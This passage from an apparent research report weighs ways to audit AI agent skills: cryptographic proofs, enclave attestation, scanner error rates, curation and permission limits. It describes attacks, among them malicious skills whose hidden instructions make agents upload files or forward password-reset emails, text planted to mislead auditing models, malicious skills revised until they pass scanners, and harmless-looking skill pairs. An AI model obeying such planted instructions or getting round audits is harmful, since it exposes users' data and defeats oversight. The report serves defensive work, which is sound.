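A language model can read a skill's written instructions, which a count of code patterns largely leaves out, but it is millions of times larger than SkillGuard's network. *Sable* (2026) presents a new proof system for language models and compares such systems by the time they take per parameter and per token, measured in picoseconds (trillionths of a second).

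For a rough estimate, suppose a 32-billion-parameter model audits a 13-kilobyte skill. At about four characters per token, the skill is about 3,300 tokens long. The auditor's instructions and a short report might bring the total to 5,000. The table uses the rates that *Sable* reports and an assumed price of $3 an hour to rent a suitable graphics processor.

| Proof system | Picoseconds per parameter and token | Zero-knowledge? | Time for one audit | Cost of one audit |
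|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 30.2 | Hides the model's parameters | 81 minutes | $4.03 |
| FlashProve | 0.56 | Yes | 90 seconds | $0.07 |
| Sable | 0.48 to 0.75 | No | 77 to 120 seconds | $0.06 to $0.10 |

These are estimates, because each team tested a different model on different hardware. FlashProve's rate comes from a model that uses only some of its parameters for each token, and from texts of 1,024 tokens. Longer texts take longer per token, since the model has to relate each token to all the earlier ones. Hardware also makes a large difference. In *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), a prover running on 24 threads of an ordinary processor proved 57.1 tokens a minute for a model with only 0.27 billion parameters, so 5,000 tokens would take 88 minutes.

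Even so, proving that a mid-sized model read a short skill once now appears to cost cents or a few dollars. Proving a thorough audit would cost more, because an agent that opens files, runs searches and reconsiders its findings can easily process a million tokens. A proof of that length would take four to seven hours and cost $13 to $20 at Sable's rates, or take 11 days and cost about $800 at zkLLM's rate.

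Some systems save work by checking only part of the model's calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) found that zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove one run of a model with seven billion parameters. The paper's own method committed to the whole calculation in 5.8 milliseconds and then opened a small part for checking. Opening that part reveals some of the model's parameters and internal values, so the method is less suitable for secret models and skills. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) proves a sample of a model's layers and does not claim zero knowledge. Its tests cover models of up to 70 billion parameters, but whoever generated the setup values used in those tests might be able to forge proofs.

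Producing any of these proofs also requires access to the model's parameters, so only Anthropic, for example, could prove that a Claude model audited a skill. The proof would also have to show that the text given to the model contained the files with hash *r*. Otherwise an operator could give the model a harmless skill instead, much as SkillGuard's operator could enter false numbers.

### Running the audit in an enclave

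In *Attestable Audit*, Imamura (2026) argues that an enclave is the practical choice for complex audits, because a zero-knowledge proof takes more computation as the calculation becomes more complex. An enclave slows the program by a roughly constant factor and requires few changes to it.

In Imamura's October 2026 design, a developer sends private code to an enclave that runs a public audit program. The enclave runs the audit with published settings and signs a report containing the verdict, those settings, and hashes of the code and the audit program. Anyone can check the audit program's hash against its public release. For software that needs compiling, a second enclave links the source code to the compiled program. Most skills wouldn't need this, because agents load the files as published.

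Imamura built the audit part in an enclave on an Intel processor. The enclave takes one Python script, checks its syntax and runs Bandit, an open-source tool that looks for common security flaws in Python code. It then produces a signed report containing the results and the script's hash. Imamura gives no timings or prices. Auditing a skill would also require hashing the whole folder and using a tool that can analyze prose, since Bandit examines only Python.

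Imamura warns that a developer, who decides which reports to publish, could run many audits and disclose only the favourable ones. A registry should therefore specify the settings it requires. This is enough for a scanner that gives the same result every time, but a language model's answer may vary between runs. If the model wrongly passes a malicious skill one time in ten, ten attempts give the developer a 65% chance of at least one "pass" with a genuine attestation. The registry could require the enclave to log each audit before it starts, so that everyone can see how many attempts came before the "pass".

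*πCreds* (Breckenridge, Fábrega et al., 2026) puts a language model inside the enclave. The system, released in June, mainly certifies facts about people, such as whether someone's purchases suggest expertise in a product, but it can also certify software. The publisher submits code, the model reviews it, and the enclave issues a credential containing the audit, the code's hash and an attestation. Before using an online service, a customer checks that the service is running code with the same hash. For a skill, the loader could instead compare the credential's hash with the hash of the downloaded files.

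The team tested this on a deliberately insecure toy web server. The model found a password-like key written into the code and a flaw that would let attackers run their own database commands. The customer could see these findings without seeing the code. The team does not report how long issuing the credential takes or what it costs.

Breckenridge and colleagues tested the system more thoroughly on a credential that scores shoppers' knowledge of electronics out of ten. An attacker who spent $20 on carefully chosen purchases could move the score an average of 1.24 points from the reference answer, compared with 0.45 points without an attack. An attacker allowed to insert any text could distort the score without limit and at no cost. A skill's author has this same freedom, because they write every file the model reads.

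The verdict can also leak private information. The team trained a model to encode a shopper's gender in its scores. An observer could recover the gender 97% to 100% of the time when the model could give any score, but only 55% to 65% of the time when each score had to stay within five points of the honest one on a 100-point scale. A "pass" or "fail" would leak less about a private skill than a written explanation, but would be less useful to a buyer.

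*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, April 2026) limits leaks of private code by restricting the auditor's answers. A buyer's agent asks questions about the code, and an auditing agent in an enclave reads the files and replies "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". Each answer carries at most two bits of information, so 40 questions reveal at most 80 bits. The code's owner commits to a hash of every file before the audit begins. If the owner changes a file during the audit, the auditor detects the mismatch and stops.

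Rowstron tried this on 21 public research codebases, treating them as private. The auditor had to decide, among other things, whether each codebase implemented the system described in its paper. Each audit took 20 to 85 minutes and used up to 1,046 requests to read or search files. When Rowstron supplied the wrong paper for each codebase, the auditor correctly reported a mismatch for all 21.

The system was less consistent on three questions that didn't depend on the paper: whether the code seemed complete, how polished it was, and whether its cryptography was correct. Between the two runs, 18 of the 63 answers changed, including 8 of the 21 on cryptography, the question most like a security audit. The enclave would have signed the answers from either run. The system also judged one codebase complete, although another AI tool found that the source files were empty skeletons.

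Rowstron emulated the enclave in these tests because the test computer lacked the hardware for a real one. The auditor sent what it read to Gemini 3 Pro Preview on Google's servers. The audits spent over 96% of their time waiting for the model, so a real enclave would probably add little delay. But the design hid the code from the buyer and not from Google. Rowstron expects model providers to offer their own enclaves.

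A malicious publisher can also include text in the files meant to mislead the auditing model. Rowstron accepts that this may succeed, but points out that the signed audit record preserves the evidence. That might deter a company that expects to end up in court, but it would do much less to deter someone who publishes malware under a false name and then disappears.

### Trust in the chip and its host

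An attestation is worthless if someone other than the enclave can sign it. Imamura cites TEE.fail, an attack that extracts signing keys from current processors by tapping the connection to their memory, using equipment that costs under $1,000. An attacker with such a key could attest that any skill had passed any audit without running it.

The attack requires physical access to the machine, so Imamura recommends that a neutral party such as a cloud company host the enclave. A publisher who ran it in their own office would have the motive and the opportunity to forge results. Breckenridge and colleagues likewise assume that attackers can't touch the hardware. They ran their prototype in Google's cloud, where Google signs the attestation and vouches that the running program matches its public source code. Users of that prototype therefore have to trust Google as well as the processor.

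Other attacks need only software. Breckenridge and colleagues cite one that forges attestations on AMD processors. Another lets a malicious host read and change the memory of protected machines on Intel processors when a feature for moving them between computers is enabled. A loader can refuse attestations from outdated or risky configurations, but this doesn't help with unreported weaknesses.

This matters more for an audit than for a short online session, because people may rely on the record for months. When a chip maker revokes a vulnerable version, every attestation made under it becomes invalid and the enclave operator has to run the audits again. A registry could face thousands of repeat audits at once. For scanners that give the same result each time, the registry could reduce the risk of forgery by requiring matching results from two makers' chips in two companies' data centres,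 since an attacker would have to forge both.

A zero-knowledge proof avoids this dependence on hardware, but it still depends on the software that produces and checks it. The flaw in Semaphore showed that such software can accept false proofs.

### What a buyer learns from an ERC-8126 score

*ERC-8126* (Cronian and Johnson, 2026), a standard for checking AI agents registered on Ethereum, also uses zero-knowledge proofs. A verification company examines up to five things: the agent's token contract, its image, any code it has on the blockchain, its web address and its wallet. None of these checks covers the skills the agent loads. Each check gives a risk score from 0 to 100, with 100 the worst, and the overall score is the average.

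The standard describes the proof as evidence that verification took place, but it doesn't define the exact statement to prove. One company might prove that it ran a full scan, while another might prove only that it correctly averaged five numbers, which it could have made up. The standard's sample code proves neither, because its "proof" is a hash of the results and the current time. The code's five checks always return the placeholder values 25, 30, 30, 15 and 20, so a company that copied it unchanged would give every agent a score of 24.

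Only the holder of the agent's wallet can see the detailed findings, so a seller who holds it knows what the checks found, while the buyer sees little more than the average score. An agent that scores 100 on the wallet check and 0 on the other four averages 20, which the standard labels "Low Risk". Scores of 5, 5, 5, 5 and 100 average 24, the same as the unremarkable results in the sample code. The seller may also lower the average by leaving an item out of the agent's registration, since some checks apply only to listed items.

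A buyer who sees a score of 24 can therefore conclude that a particular company reported that average, but cannot rule out a critical problem. The score also isn't tied to the content hash of a specific version of the agent's software. Cronian and Johnson warn that verification reflects a point in time and doesn't guarantee future behaviour. For a skill, a buyer would learn much more from the worst score and a list of findings, both tied to the content hash.

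### Proof that a weak check ran

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) measures the difference between running a check and being safe. A guardrail is a filter that examines what an agent receives, does or writes. The researchers ran OpenClaw agents and their guardrails in an Amazon enclave so that users could confirm that the guardrail had run before they received a reply. They then altered the guardrail's code, the attestation or the reply 210 times, and verification detected every change.

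The enclave increased delays by 34% on average. It also needed a server costing $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for an ordinary server that could run the agent. But an audit needs the enclave only while the scan is running, so a one-minute scan would cost about a third of a cent.

One of the guardrails, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of the unsafe material in the test. For the other 46%, the enclave could still have signed a valid attestation that the guardrail had run. Jin and colleagues therefore warn that their proof "should not be interpreted or advertised as proof-of-safety". They add that the guardrail has to be open source for users to know what ran, which also lets a malicious developer study it for ways around it.

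A skill registry that publishes its scanner could update the scanner's rules often, so a skill that passes today might fail next month. Execution proofs would help because they identify the exact scanner version used. If someone discovers that version 1.2 misses a type of attack, the registry can find and recheck every skill audited with it.

Horizen Labs' *Agentic Services Marketplace* describes a planned service, CodeAuditor, that would run security tools on a codebase and have a language model judge the quality of the resulting report. A zero-knowledge proof would then show that the judge's scores met a minimum standard and that the report concerned one exact version of the code. Horizen Labs tells buyers in advance that the proof would not show that the code is free of vulnerabilities or that the judge is unbiased. The scores would be produced outside the proof, so a buyer would also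 need separate evidence that the judge gave them.

### The four kinds of evidence compared

A registry can combine these methods, for example by requiring an execution proof from a scanner and a signature, named or anonymous, from a person who has read the skill's instructions. The times below come from tests on different machines, so they show only the rough scale.

| Evidence | What it proves | What it can hide | Cost | What users have to trust |
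|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | The holder of this key gave this verdict | The skill's files, if the record contains only their hash | Under a millisecond | The auditor's honesty, skill and care of the key |
| Membership proof | Someone in the accredited group gave this verdict | Which member it was, and the files | Under half a second to make and 9 milliseconds to check | The registry's choice of members, and the proof software |
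| Zero-knowledge execution proof | This program gave this verdict on files with this hash, if the circuit covers every step | The files, and the scanner's rules if necessary | $0.001 for SkillGuard's partial proof; about 80 seconds for a small compiler; an estimated 1 to 81 minutes for one reading by a language model | The quality of the audit program, and the proof software |
| Enclave attestation | The same, if the program hashes the files it examines | The files, unless the program sends them to an outside model | The normal running time plus about a third; 0.1 seconds to sign and 5 milliseconds to check | The quality of the audit program, the chip maker and the host |

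## The case for curation and containment over audit badges

An execution proof is no more useful than the audit it covers, as the test of Llama Guard 3 showed. Sceptics therefore want users to rely on audit badges as little as possible. They recommend installing skills only from a short approved list, pinning each skill to one version and restricting what it can do when it runs.

### A short list from known sources

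Trail of Bits, a security consultancy, states this view most bluntly in *The sorry state of skill distribution*, published in June 2026. Its researchers got malicious skills past ClawHub's scanning, Cisco's skill scanner and all three scanners on the marketplace skills.sh, mostly with less than an hour's work. They blame both the scanners' quality and the attacker's ability to keep revising a skill until it passes while the scanner stays the same.

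Some skills would be hard for even a much better scanner to judge, because an instruction that helps on one company's network can do harm on another. Legitimate skills can also look malicious. Anthropic's skills for Office documents include a script that loads extra compiled code into LibreOffice, probably to get around a restriction in the sandbox where Anthropic's agent runs. A scanner that blocked all such behaviour would block these skills, but one that accepted the explanation written in the script would also let through an attacker's script with a plausible explanation.

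Trail of Bits strongly discourages using ClawHub, skills.sh and similar marketplaces for agents that work in sensitive settings. It advises organisations to run their own marketplaces, pin skills to specific versions, control who can add or update them, and treat public repositories as untrusted code. The collections it recommends include its own, but organisations can follow the advice without using that one.

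A curator could not keep up with a whole public registry. Xiong and Zhang found that ClawHub grew from 33,399 listings to 65,175 in 91 days, or about 350 a day. If a careful review took an hour, the new listings alone would have occupied 44 people working eight hours every day. But the most-downloaded 1% of skills, about 650, accounted for 21% of all downloads, and one person could review those in about four months at the same rate.

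### Untrusted until someone verifies it

In *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, Metere (2026) similarly argues that the software running an agent should treat every skill as untrusted code until someone verifies it, regardless of who signed it or which registry it came from.

An untrusted skill can still run. Before any action that the software could not undo, such as sending an email or making a payment, it pauses until a person approves. Reversible actions, such as editing a file that the software can restore, go ahead. The weakness of this arrangement is that people who face too many requests approve them without reading. Metere therefore lets verified skills run with fewer interruptions:

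| Level | What someone has done | Which irreversible actions need a person's approval |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified | Nothing | All of them |
| Declared | A trusted signer has examined the skill and vouches that it stays within its declared permissions | Those outside the declared permissions |
| Tested | The skill has also passed trials with agents that try to do damage | The same, and the software stops the session if its log and the files disagree |
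| Formal | A tool has produced a machine-checkable proof that the skill stays within its permissions | The same as for "tested" |

In May 2026, Metere described the last level as an aspiration. The operator sets a skill's level before a session begins, and nothing can raise it until the session ends.

To reach "tested", a skill has to meet what Metere calls a biconditional criterion. The tester compares a set of files before and after a run, then checks the list of changes against the list of irreversible actions that the log records as approved and completed. Each entry in the lists names an operation and its target. The skill passes if every change has a matching record and every record has a matching change.

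Suppose the CSV skill has permission to overwrite a file called summary.txt:

| Actions in the log | What actually happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrote summary.txt | summary.txt changed | Pass |
| Overwrote summary.txt | summary.txt and budget.csv changed | Fail: one change bypassed the approval step |
| Overwrote summary.txt | No file changed | Fail: the record is false, or the write failed unnoticed |
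| Overwrote summary.txt | Only budget.csv changed | Fail: the action hit the wrong target |
| Overwrote summary.txt | summary.txt changed, but its totals are false | Pass |
| None | No file changed, but budget.csv leaked through an unmonitored channel | Pass |

Metere acknowledges the problem in the last two rows. The criterion is also weak as a test of skills because it checks whether the log is accurate, not whether the actions were harmless. In Metere's main experiment, simulated agents kept trying to alter or delete files, and the software approved every request. All 5,400 runs without a planted fault passed because the log matched what happened to the files. A skill that had declared permission to delete files could apparently delete them and still reach "tested" if the log recorded the deletions.

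The comparison also caught the planted fault in all 21,600 other runs. Each fault was a mismatch between the two lists, so this mainly confirms that the software compares lists correctly. In a second experiment, language models from ten families wrote 4,816 requests meant to be harmful and 4,908 legitimate ones. The full system, which adds other filters, blocked 0.6% of the legitimate requests and 80.2% of those meant to be harmful. Metere, whose company Enclawed makes the software, says the attacking models had failed to make the other 19.8% harmful.

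### How often audits are wrong

The argument against badges is stronger if audits are often wrong, and published error rates differ greatly. Three teams have tested how well their own methods recognise malicious skills. Shen and colleagues tested a version of SIGIL's committee. Lv, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Security Auditing and Robustness Enhancement for Untrusted Agent Skills*, tested a method that gathers evidence from all of a skill's files and labels the skill benign, suspicious or malicious. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Securing the AI Agent*, tested their Tencent laboratory's scanner with nine language models. Xiong and Zhang, by contrast, compared the verdicts of ClawHub's three scanners with those of two human reviewers.

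| Audit | Sample | Who decided the right answers | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIGIL's committee | 779 malicious and 300 benign skills | The research team, with scanners suggesting candidates | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| Method of Lv and colleagues | 404 skills | The research team | 1.7%, including those it called only "suspicious" | Not stated separately |
| Tencent's scanner | 390 malicious and 166 benign skills, judging by the published rates | The laboratory's own benchmark | 0.3% to 5.1% | 1.2% to 18.7% |
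| ClawHub's language-model scanner | 180 skills, weighted to represent 276 | Two reviewers who had not seen the scanners' results | 39% | 19% |
| ClawHub's static scanner | The same | The same | 78% | 5% |
| VirusTotal on ClawHub | The same | The same | 75% | 15% |

The figures for ClawHub look much worse partly because the reviewers flagged any skill with a definite concern that deserved human attention, including risks to privacy or money. A scanner built to find malware would miss many of these. The 276 skills may also not be typical, because they were the ones whose archived files exactly matched the registry's. Still, this is the only test of the four in which people with no stake in the scanners decided which skills should be flagged. Even among skills that no scanner had flagged, the reviewers would have flagged 24%.

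The better results come from easier conditions than those in a real registry. Scanners helped select the skills for SIGIL's test, and some of the audit methods in the test were also scanners. The "committee" was six programs with equal votes, and it approved a skill if at least four classified it as safe. It had no human members or reputations, so Shen and colleagues warn that the result doesn't directly estimate a real committee's accuracy.

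Adding more programs doesn't necessarily help. The best single program in SIGIL's test missed 5.7% of malicious skills and raised no false alarms. The committee missed fewer but blocked about 14 of the 300 benign skills. When the team modelled a seventh program of average quality and required five "safe" votes, misses fell to 0.6% and false alarms rose to 15.4%.

Lv and colleagues reconstructed many of their malicious samples and developed parts of the benchmark alongside the method. The method's last step compares a skill with reworded versions of the same attack, which an auditor facing one new skill would not normally have. Without that step, the method failed to label 4.3% of malicious skills as malicious. An audit also has to cover every file. In an earlier test in the same study, a simpler program identified none of the malicious skills when it read only SKILL.md, but two thirds when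 it read the whole folder.

The scanner's language model also affects the verdict. Given the same audit instructions, Tencent's scanner raised false alarms on 1.2% of benign skills with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 18.7% with GPT 5.5. An audit record that names the scanner but not the model would omit much of what determines the verdict.

Another kind of audit compares what a skill declares with what it does. Unit 42's *Trust No Skill* describes a program that sorts behaviour into 29 capabilities, such as reading files or sending data over a network. The program compares the capabilities in a skill's metadata with those in its code and instructions. Of 49,943 OpenClaw skills, 80.0% had at least one mismatch. *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills* (Wu, Li and Liu, 2026), the research paper behind *Trust No Skill*, gives 91.0% under a fuller count.

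Few of those skills are likely to be malicious. The program attributed 81.1% of the mismatches it classified to careless development, such as poor documentation. It predicted multi-step attacks in 2,490 skills, or 5.0% of the total, but nobody confirmed these by running the skills. In a test on 906 skills, it detected malicious ones with an F1 score of 0.949. F1 combines the share of malicious skills caught with the share of alarms that were correct, and a perfect detector scores 1. Unit 42 warns that an attacker who had read the paper could write descriptions to confuse the program.

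In *Skillsets on the Chain*, Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) checked this kind of comparison by hand. They annotated 1,478 features of 171 popular ClawHub skills, and their system, TrustAgentNet, matched 83.9% of their annotations. It did well on structural features, such as how an agent starts the skill, but much worse on the 257 behavioural features, where its accuracy was 76.8% and its precision and recall were only about 50%. If each feature was a yes-or-no question, always giving the more common answer would have been right about 76% of the time, so TrustAgentNet was barely better than a fixed answer on the features that matter most for safety. The study also measures only agreement with a skill's description, so a skill that openly describes its harmful behaviour could score perfectly.

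Because scanners disagree, a registry must also choose between very different policies. Of the 61,990 ClawHub skills that all three scanners covered, at least one scanner flagged 24,148, and all three flagged only 446. Blocking every flagged skill would remove 39% of them, while blocking only those flagged by all three scanners would remove 0.7%.

### What a "pass" is worth

A user needs to know how likely it is that a skill that passed its audit is malicious. That depends on how common malicious skills are as well as on the audit's error rates. Suppose a registry has 100,000 skills, 5% of them malicious, and an auditor with the same error rates as SIGIL's committee examines them all. The 5% figure is the share of skills in which Unit 42 predicted multi-step attacks.

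Of the 5,000 malicious skills, the auditor misses 1.48%, or 74, and blocks 4,926. Of the 95,000 harmless skills, it wrongly blocks 4.52%, or 4,294, and passes 90,706. A skill that passes therefore has about a 1 in 1,200 chance of being malicious (74 in 90,780). A blocked skill has a 47% chance of being harmless (4,294 in 9,220).

In general, let *b* be the share of skills that are malicious, *m* the share of malicious skills that the auditor misses and *f* the share of harmless skills that the auditor blocks. Then

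P(malicious, given a pass) = *bm* / [*bm* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)]

P(harmless, given a block) = (1 − *b*)*f* / [(1 − *b*)*f* + *b*(1 − *m*)].

The table adds a lower base rate, 0.16% from *Do Not Mention This to the User*, and a higher one, Koi's 12% from the first wave of attacks. The last two columns assume that an auditor recognises malicious skills only as well as ClawHub's language-model scanner recognised the reviewers' broader concerns.

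| Malicious skills in the registry | SIGIL's rates: passed skill is malicious | SIGIL's rates: blocked skill is harmless | ClawHub scanner's rates: passed skill is malicious | ClawHub scanner's rates: blocked skill is harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% | 1 in 40,000 | 97% | 1 in 1,300 | 99.5% |
| 5% | 1 in 1,200 | 47% | 1 in 41 | 85% |
| 12% | 1 in 470 | 25% | 1 in 16 | 69% |

A pass divides the odds that a skill is malicious by (1 − *f*)/*m*, where *f* is the false-positive rate and *m* is the miss rate, whatever the base rate. At SIGIL's rates this factor is about 65, so the badge is very informative. At the ClawHub scanner's rates it is about 2, so a skill with a badge would be roughly half as risky as one picked at random.

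Studies usually report accuracy first, but accuracy doesn't show this difference. If 0.16% of skills are malicious, a program that passes everything is 99.84% accurate but protects nobody. SIGIL's committee would be less accurate than that program in such a registry, because it would block about 29 harmless skills for each malicious one. Most of the burden would fall on honest developers, who would need a quick way to appeal.

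These calculations also assume that attackers submit a skill once and accept the result. If each new version of a malicious skill had an independent 1.48% chance of getting through, an attacker would have an even chance of success within 47 attempts. An attacker who learned from each rejection would need fewer. Error rates measured on a fixed collection are therefore a better guide to careless attackers than to the kind that Trail of Bits imitated.

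### Limiting what a skill can do

Permission limits can protect a user even when an audit is wrong. Suppose a skill that summarizes CSV files contains a hidden instruction to upload them, and the audit misses it. The skill has to read a file and write a summary, but it doesn't need the internet. If the operating system denies it network access, the upload fails.

According to *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026), OpenClaw in early 2026 had no default sandbox separating skills from the part of the software that selects which commands to run.

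SIGIL's loader, which compares each skill's declared permissions with the user's, also limits combinations of skills. When an agent loads several skills for one task, it needs further approval to use any permission they don't all share. This prevents a skill that can only read files from using another skill's permission to send email. But if two skills share no permissions, every action needs approval, which brings back the problem of people approving requests without reading them.

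Shen and colleagues tested this rule on 33 malicious skills that attack through other skills and report that it stopped 90.2% of them. They attribute the remainder to one case that stayed within the shared permissions, although 9.8% of 33 is about three cases. The loader also passes the list of permissions to the model as text, which the model might ignore, so other software has to refuse any call outside the list.

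Strict limits would be hard to introduce across an existing registry. Xiong and Zhang found signs of command execution in 58% of the ClawHub skills they could read and of network access in 57%. Their detector counts evidence as slight as a web address, so these figures probably overstate what the skills need. Still, a skill that can run any command is hard to restrict by listing permissions. Many benign skills also have inaccurate permission lists. More than half of the mismatches Wu and colleagues found were capabilities that a skill used but didn't declare, so blocking every undeclared action would break many skills whose developers had only been careless.

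Sandboxes can also fail. Trail of Bits warns that people can no longer assume a virtual machine (a simulated computer often used as a sandbox) will contain a sufficiently advanced agent.

### The auditors' reply

Supporters of audits can answer that curation is a form of auditing, because someone has to examine a skill before adding it to an approved list. Pinning the version ties that judgement to particular files. An entry on the list is in effect an audit record from a single accepted auditor, usually with no stated method or expiry date. Metere's scheme also depends on audits. A skill becomes "declared" only after a trusted signer has examined it, and "tested" applies only to the exact hash that went through the trials.

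A short list also favours developers who are already well known. A curator who reviewed only the top 1% of ClawHub would leave out skills that account for 79% of downloads, including every new skill without an audience yet. An audit record lets an unknown developer's skill compete on its contents, and automated audits are cheap enough for small developers. The most expensive method that Shen and colleagues measured used about 419,000 tokens per skill. That is 2.8% of the monthly allowance they assume for a $20 subscription, or about 56 cents. A careful human review would cost far more, which might be more than a small developer could pay.

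The best argument for audits is that some skills need dangerous permissions to do their job. A skill that answers email has to read the inbox and send messages. If its instructions also tell the agent to forward password-reset emails to a stranger, the agent can do so without exceeding its permissions. The user could restrict the agent to replying to people who have already emailed, but an attacker could email first. Approving every message by hand would work only as long as the user kept reading them. The most reliable way to find such an instruction is to read the skill before installing it, which few users will do themselves.

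## Whether a changed hash is the right signal for a new audit

SIGIL and similar designs treat an audit of a skill as valid until the content hash of the skill's files changes. But the hash only tracks the files, while users care about what the agent does. The agent's behavior can change even when the files stay the same, and correcting a spelling mistake voids every audit of the skill even if the correction makes no difference to the agent. Whether voiding audits at every hash change is a good rule depends on how common these two cases are and how much work they take to handle.

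### What can change while the hash stays the same

A skill's instructions can send the agent to a web page, and whoever runs the page can rewrite it after the audit. In *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, Constantin (2026) reports that in June the security company AIR got a harmless test skill past the scanners it tried and changed outside content the skill relied on. By its own count, AIR reached about 26,000 agents.

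The packages a skill uses can also change while its hash stays the same. One of OWASP's examples is a script that requires "requests>=2.25.0", which means version 2.25.0 or later of a common Python package. The auditor may have reviewed version 2.31, while the user's computer installs a version released this morning. The hash is the same in both cases because the requirement in the skill's files hasn't changed. Similarly, a skill that sends text to an online translation service depends on whatever the service returns.

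The user may also switch to a new model. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, gave three Claude models the same skills and requests to fetch and run outside code. Haiku 4.5 started to do so in all 39 trials, Opus 4.7 downloaded the code but stopped there, and Sonnet 4.6 refused. Ordinary instructions seem to affect different models more similarly. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skill Evolution*, added rules to skills and measured how much more often models then followed them. Older and newer models from the same family gained by similar amounts, with any average difference probably under eight percentage points. An audit that reports what the files tell an agent to do therefore stays fairly accurate when the model changes, but one based on trials with a single model does not, because its results also depend on what that model would refuse.

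### Skills that are harmful only together

An agent with one skill that reads files and another that sends data over the internet can send files over the internet. Wang, Qian and colleagues looked for such pairs among 1,520 skills from ClawHub. They sorted the skills by eight capabilities and listed ten combinations they considered dangerous. Individually, 651 of the skills contained none of the ten. Of the 211,575 possible pairs of these skills, 47,075 (22%) contained at least one.

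Most of the hits were false alarms, since the program detected capabilities by matching patterns in text. A person checked 200 hits with help from two language models, and the team estimates from this sample that 18% of all hits were real risks (95% confidence interval 11% to 27%). With a further assumption about how the hits overlap, this gives roughly 8,600 risky pairs, or 4% of the total. A risky pair is one that an attacker or a confused agent could misuse, so finding one is a much weaker result than finding an attack.

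It is less clear how often agents misuse such pairs. When Wang, Qian and colleagues kept the request the same and varied only the skills, the models complied most often with no skills installed, in 17 of 18 trials, so the explicit request seems to have mattered more than the pair. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) tested a subtler case, in which one skill finds a target and another acts on it. Agents did harm in none of the trials with only the first skill and in 1.4% with only the second. With both, DeepSeek-V4 did harm in over 90% of trials. GPT-5.5 also had a high rate and GPT-5.4 a lower one, so a user who upgraded from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 could have become less safe without any skill's hash changing.

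SIGIL addresses this with its rule on permissions that the loaded skills do not all share, which stopped 90.2% of the attacks in the test described earlier. Shen and colleagues limit their claim to permissions. The rule does not stop one skill from misleading another through its output, its name or the format of its data. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* tested something close to this.

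Auditors could issue records for pairs of skills, each naming two content hashes, but ClawHub's 65,175 listings in June form 2.1 billion pairs. Checking only the skills that one user has is far easier, since twenty skills form 190 pairs. The checker that Wang, Qian and colleagues built takes under a millisecond per installation, although it detects only the ten combinations on their list. The check should run when the user installs another skill, which doesn't change any hash.

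### Bringing outside content under the audit

The gap left by packages is the easiest of these to close. OWASP recommends pinning every package, including those that other packages need, to an exact hash instead of a range of versions. If the list of pinned packages sits in the skill's folder, the skill's content hash covers the list and therefore the exact packages. Python's installer supports this by requiring a hash for every package once the list gives a hash for one. The auditor still has to say whether they examined the packages or only noted which ones the skill uses. The drawback is that a security fix in any package now requires a new version of the skill, and so a new audit.

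Linked instructions are harder to cover with a hash. OWASP warns that controls on code integrity "cannot pin or verify" outside documentation. That is true of a live link, but a developer can often copy the page into the folder instead. Alternatively, the developer could put the page's hash in SKILL.md, and the loader could fetch the page and refuse it if the hash differs. The loader would have to do this itself, because a model might ignore an instruction to check. A registry could also ban links to instructions that it cannot pin. Snyk's survey found dependencies of this kind in only 2.9% of ClawHub's skills, so a ban would inconvenience few developers. The ban could not cover every web address, because a weather skill, for example, has to fetch new data each time.

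Network limits can help with skills like that one. The user's software could let the weather skill contact only its forecasting service. This gives no protection if the forecasting service itself turns malicious, and only weak protection if the permitted address is a large host such as GitHub, where an attacker can also publish.

An expiry date limits how long an audit record can stand after a change in something the auditor could not pin. If records last 90 days and a linked page turns malicious at a random point in that period, the record will stand for another 45 days on average. Shorter periods reduce the exposure but require more audits. Even if no developer ever edited a skill, ClawHub's June listings would need 724 repeat audits a day with 90-day records and 2,173 with 30-day records.

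Expiry dates also handle a change of model poorly, because an audit may expire months after the change or when no model has changed. The audit record could instead name the models used in any trials, and the loader could warn a user who runs a different one. Repeating an automated audit of every listing after a major model release would be affordable. It would cost about $36,000 at the 56 cents per skill estimated earlier for the most expensive method in SIGIL's tests.

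### What strict voiding costs

With enough of these measures in place, an unchanged hash is fairly good evidence that an audit still applies. But a changed hash doesn't necessarily mean that a new audit is needed, because many changes are trivial.

SIGIL treats every change alike. An update becomes a new version and goes through the whole audit again. The developer pays a publication fee of

fee = *N* × (*a* + *bL*),

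where *N* is the number of auditors (at least five), *a* is a flat payment, *b* is a rate per token and *L* is the length of the whole skill in tokens. If the CSV skill is 3,300 tokens long and the developer corrects one misspelt word, *L* is still about 3,300, and the fee is about the same as for the first audit.

SIGIL pays auditors in proportion to their reputation and refunds the rest of the fee to the developer. Leaving aside the registry's own cut, five newcomers who agree would receive a tenth of the fee, and five auditors with full reputation would receive all of it. A new audit for a typo correction a year later could therefore cost more than the original audit if the auditors have more reputation by then.

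The total depends on how often developers update their skills. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *How Agent Skills Evolve*, collected 750,898 commits (saved changes) to 84,200 skills on GitHub, an average of about nine per skill, but they kept only skills with more than three commits, which excludes the many that developers write once and leave alone. Wang, Zhao and colleagues sampled more evenly and found that developers had revised at least 40% of 7,959 skill files. Xiong and Zhang found that 41% of listings on ClawHub had more than one version. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026), which examined software engineering skills there, found one with 72 versions, as well as series of releases in which nothing of substance had changed.

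The table applies three rates to ClawHub's 65,175 listings. It counts only repeat audits, on top of one first audit for each skill.

| Basis for the estimate | Updates per skill | Repeat audits | Reviews, at five per audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiong and Zhang: 41% of listings have several versions, counted here as one update each | 0.41 | 27,000 | 135,000 |
| Wang, Zhao and colleagues: 6,957 revisions to 7,959 files | 0.87 | 57,000 | 285,000 |
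| Huang and colleagues: about 667,000 revisions, spread over the 296,051 files they started from | 2.25 | 147,000 | 734,000 |

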